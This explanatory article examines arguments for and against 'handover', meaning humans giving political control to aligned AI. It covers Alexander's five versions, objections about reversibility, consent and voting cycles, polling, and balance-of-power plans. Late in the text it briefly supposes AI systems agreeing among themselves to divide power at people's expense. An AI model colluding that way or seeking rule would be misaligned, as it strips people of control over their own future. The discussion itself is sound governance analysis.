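Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handover in an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans as ruler of the Earth even if human interests suffer, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. People who choose handover still put their own interests first, and give control to aligned AI because they expect to live better under it. Alexander finds that expectation plausible.

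He names five versions, ranging from a limited guardian to full rule: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name alludes to Turkey, where the army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. It seized power in 1960 and 1980 and both times restored elected government within about three years. In 1997 it forced out an elected prime minister whom it considered too Islamist, without taking over itself. Later governments reduced the army's influence, and a coup attempt in 2016 failed.

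Turkey's civilians could end the military's guardianship because its officers were no cleverer than anyone else and depended on conscripts, taxes and public support. An AI guardian that had surpassed everyone could keep its role indefinitely. It could also decide for itself what counted as a threat to the constitution, as the generals did in 1997.

In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. Under an AI night watchman, people might still debate and vote on schools and taxes, but they could no longer start a war. An AI president would leave them less to decide. In principle they could vote it out, but only if the AI systems that ran the police and the ministries complied with the result.

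In the God version, once people were convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit" (quoted from the essay in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). Teslo, a scientist and writer, thinks Alexander prefers this version. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover.

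Alexander also argues that the state is a service provider. If so, people should judge a government mainly by the safety, health and prosperity it provides, and may sensibly replace it with an AI system that provides more, just as passengers let a pilot fly the plane. Amodei rejects this reasoning in his reply to Axios, because he holds that self-determination is worth keeping even when it makes government less efficient.

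But even someone who cares only about good services should want to be able to change provider. Suppose government by humans is worth 6 a year to people, while government by AI has a 70% chance of being worth 10, if the AI is benevolent, and a 30% chance of being worth nothing. A permanent handover is then worth 7 a year on average, slightly better than keeping human government. If people could dismiss the AI after one bad year and go back to human government, however, handing over would be worth nearly 8.8 a year in the long run. The extra value comes from being able to reverse the decision, which the God version does not allow.

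Teslo makes a related objection, that it is unclear how people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. Her main objection is about consent, because handover would bind everyone and she finds it hard to see most of humanity agreeing to it, or what democracy would mean afterwards. People would be comfortable but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. In Bales's terms, they would keep their welfare but lose their influence as a species.

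Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, goes further and declares, "I do not consent." He argues that perfect alignment is impossible because a person or a society is a coalition of competing wills, with no single will for an AI to follow. In his view, a ruler that permanently ended this competition would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist.

A standard puzzle from voting theory supports part of Zhou's argument. Three neighbours have to decide what to build on an empty site. Ann would most like a park, then a school, then flats. Ben would most like a school, then flats, then a park, and Carla would most like flats, then a park, then a school. Two of the three prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the flats, and two prefer the flats to the park. Whatever an AI builds, a majority would prefer something else, so it cannot simply do what people want.

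Elections have the same problem, but the losers can try again at the next one. So Zhou's objection is strongest against an AI that arranges everything, and weaker against a night-watchman AI that leaves most disputes to people. The objection also doesn't show that an AI must be a bad ruler. A well-meaning human ruler would face the same conflicting preferences, and some rulers handle them much better than others.

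### What the public thinks

Many people close to AI development may accept handover. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of this view, and that it is more common among people in core roles at the companies. Her estimate is an impression from conversations in one city, and it includes some people who are resigned to handover rather than in favour of it. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles and that only some of those who hold it think handover is good.

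The wider public seems much less keen, although the evidence is indirect. Williams calls handover extremely unpopular. Castro reports that a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. She adds that a November survey by the University of Southern California's Annenberg school found broad support for greater oversight of AI.

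These answers do not measure opinion on handover, since people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill. Pollsters could measure it by describing particular versions of handover, such as an AI that could only prevent wars, and asking people whether they would accept each one if they could never reverse it. Politicians already see a political opportunity in the issue. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said in November that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

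### Whether anything stable lies in between

Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but *Being Against Handoverism* argues that every other plan he knows of for building superintelligence involves something worse or would soon fail. He writes that company leaders talk about human control and democracy in the hope that someone will work out the details later. The only alternative he accepts is not building superintelligence at all.

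Competition is one reason to expect a plan for human control to fail. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observes that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because those that do succeed. If a government that checks its AI's decisions loses to one that doesn't, human control will disappear even if nobody wants it to.

OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* offers a possible answer, arguing for a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. Parekh similarly expects billions of AI systems working for eight billion people, with no single system in charge. If each large group had its own capable AI, an AI that misbehaved would face many others. But OpenAI also warns against a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions of people, so the balance would require some control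 over who has access to which capabilities. The balance also protects people only while the AI systems remain loyal to different human groups. If the systems agreed among themselves to divide power at people's expense, people would have little power to stop them.

The best answer to Mowshowitz is probably AI that wants to carry out people's decisions, including those it considers mistaken. He could object that this is still handover, because people would be relying on the goodwill of something they could not defeat. But by that standard, most democracies have already handed over control to their armies. The arrangement differs from handover because people still make the final decisions, and AI that wanted them to do so would have its own reason to keep the arrangement stable.

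This answer depends on developers creating that motive and checking that they have succeeded, which they cannot yet do reliably. It would also have to survive competition. Greenblatt's argument suggests that AI that defers to people only about how to use what it gains might compete nearly as well as AI that defers to nobody. Another danger is that people would keep only formal power, approving advice they could not understand. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

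Mowshowitz's preferred option, a ban on superintelligence, also has a stability problem. Competition would threaten the ban because a government that secretly broke it could gain an enormous advantage. As the forbidden systems became cheaper to build, governments would have to search more places for them and would be tempted to let AI do the searching. If the ban lasted long enough, something like Alexander's night watchman might end up enforcing it.

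A temporary limit would require less of governments, and it would give researchers time to test whether AI can be made to accept being overruled, using systems that people could still switch off. If the tests went badly, governments could extend the limit. If they went well, people could still choose between staying in charge and handing over power, a choice they might not get again if they handed over power first.
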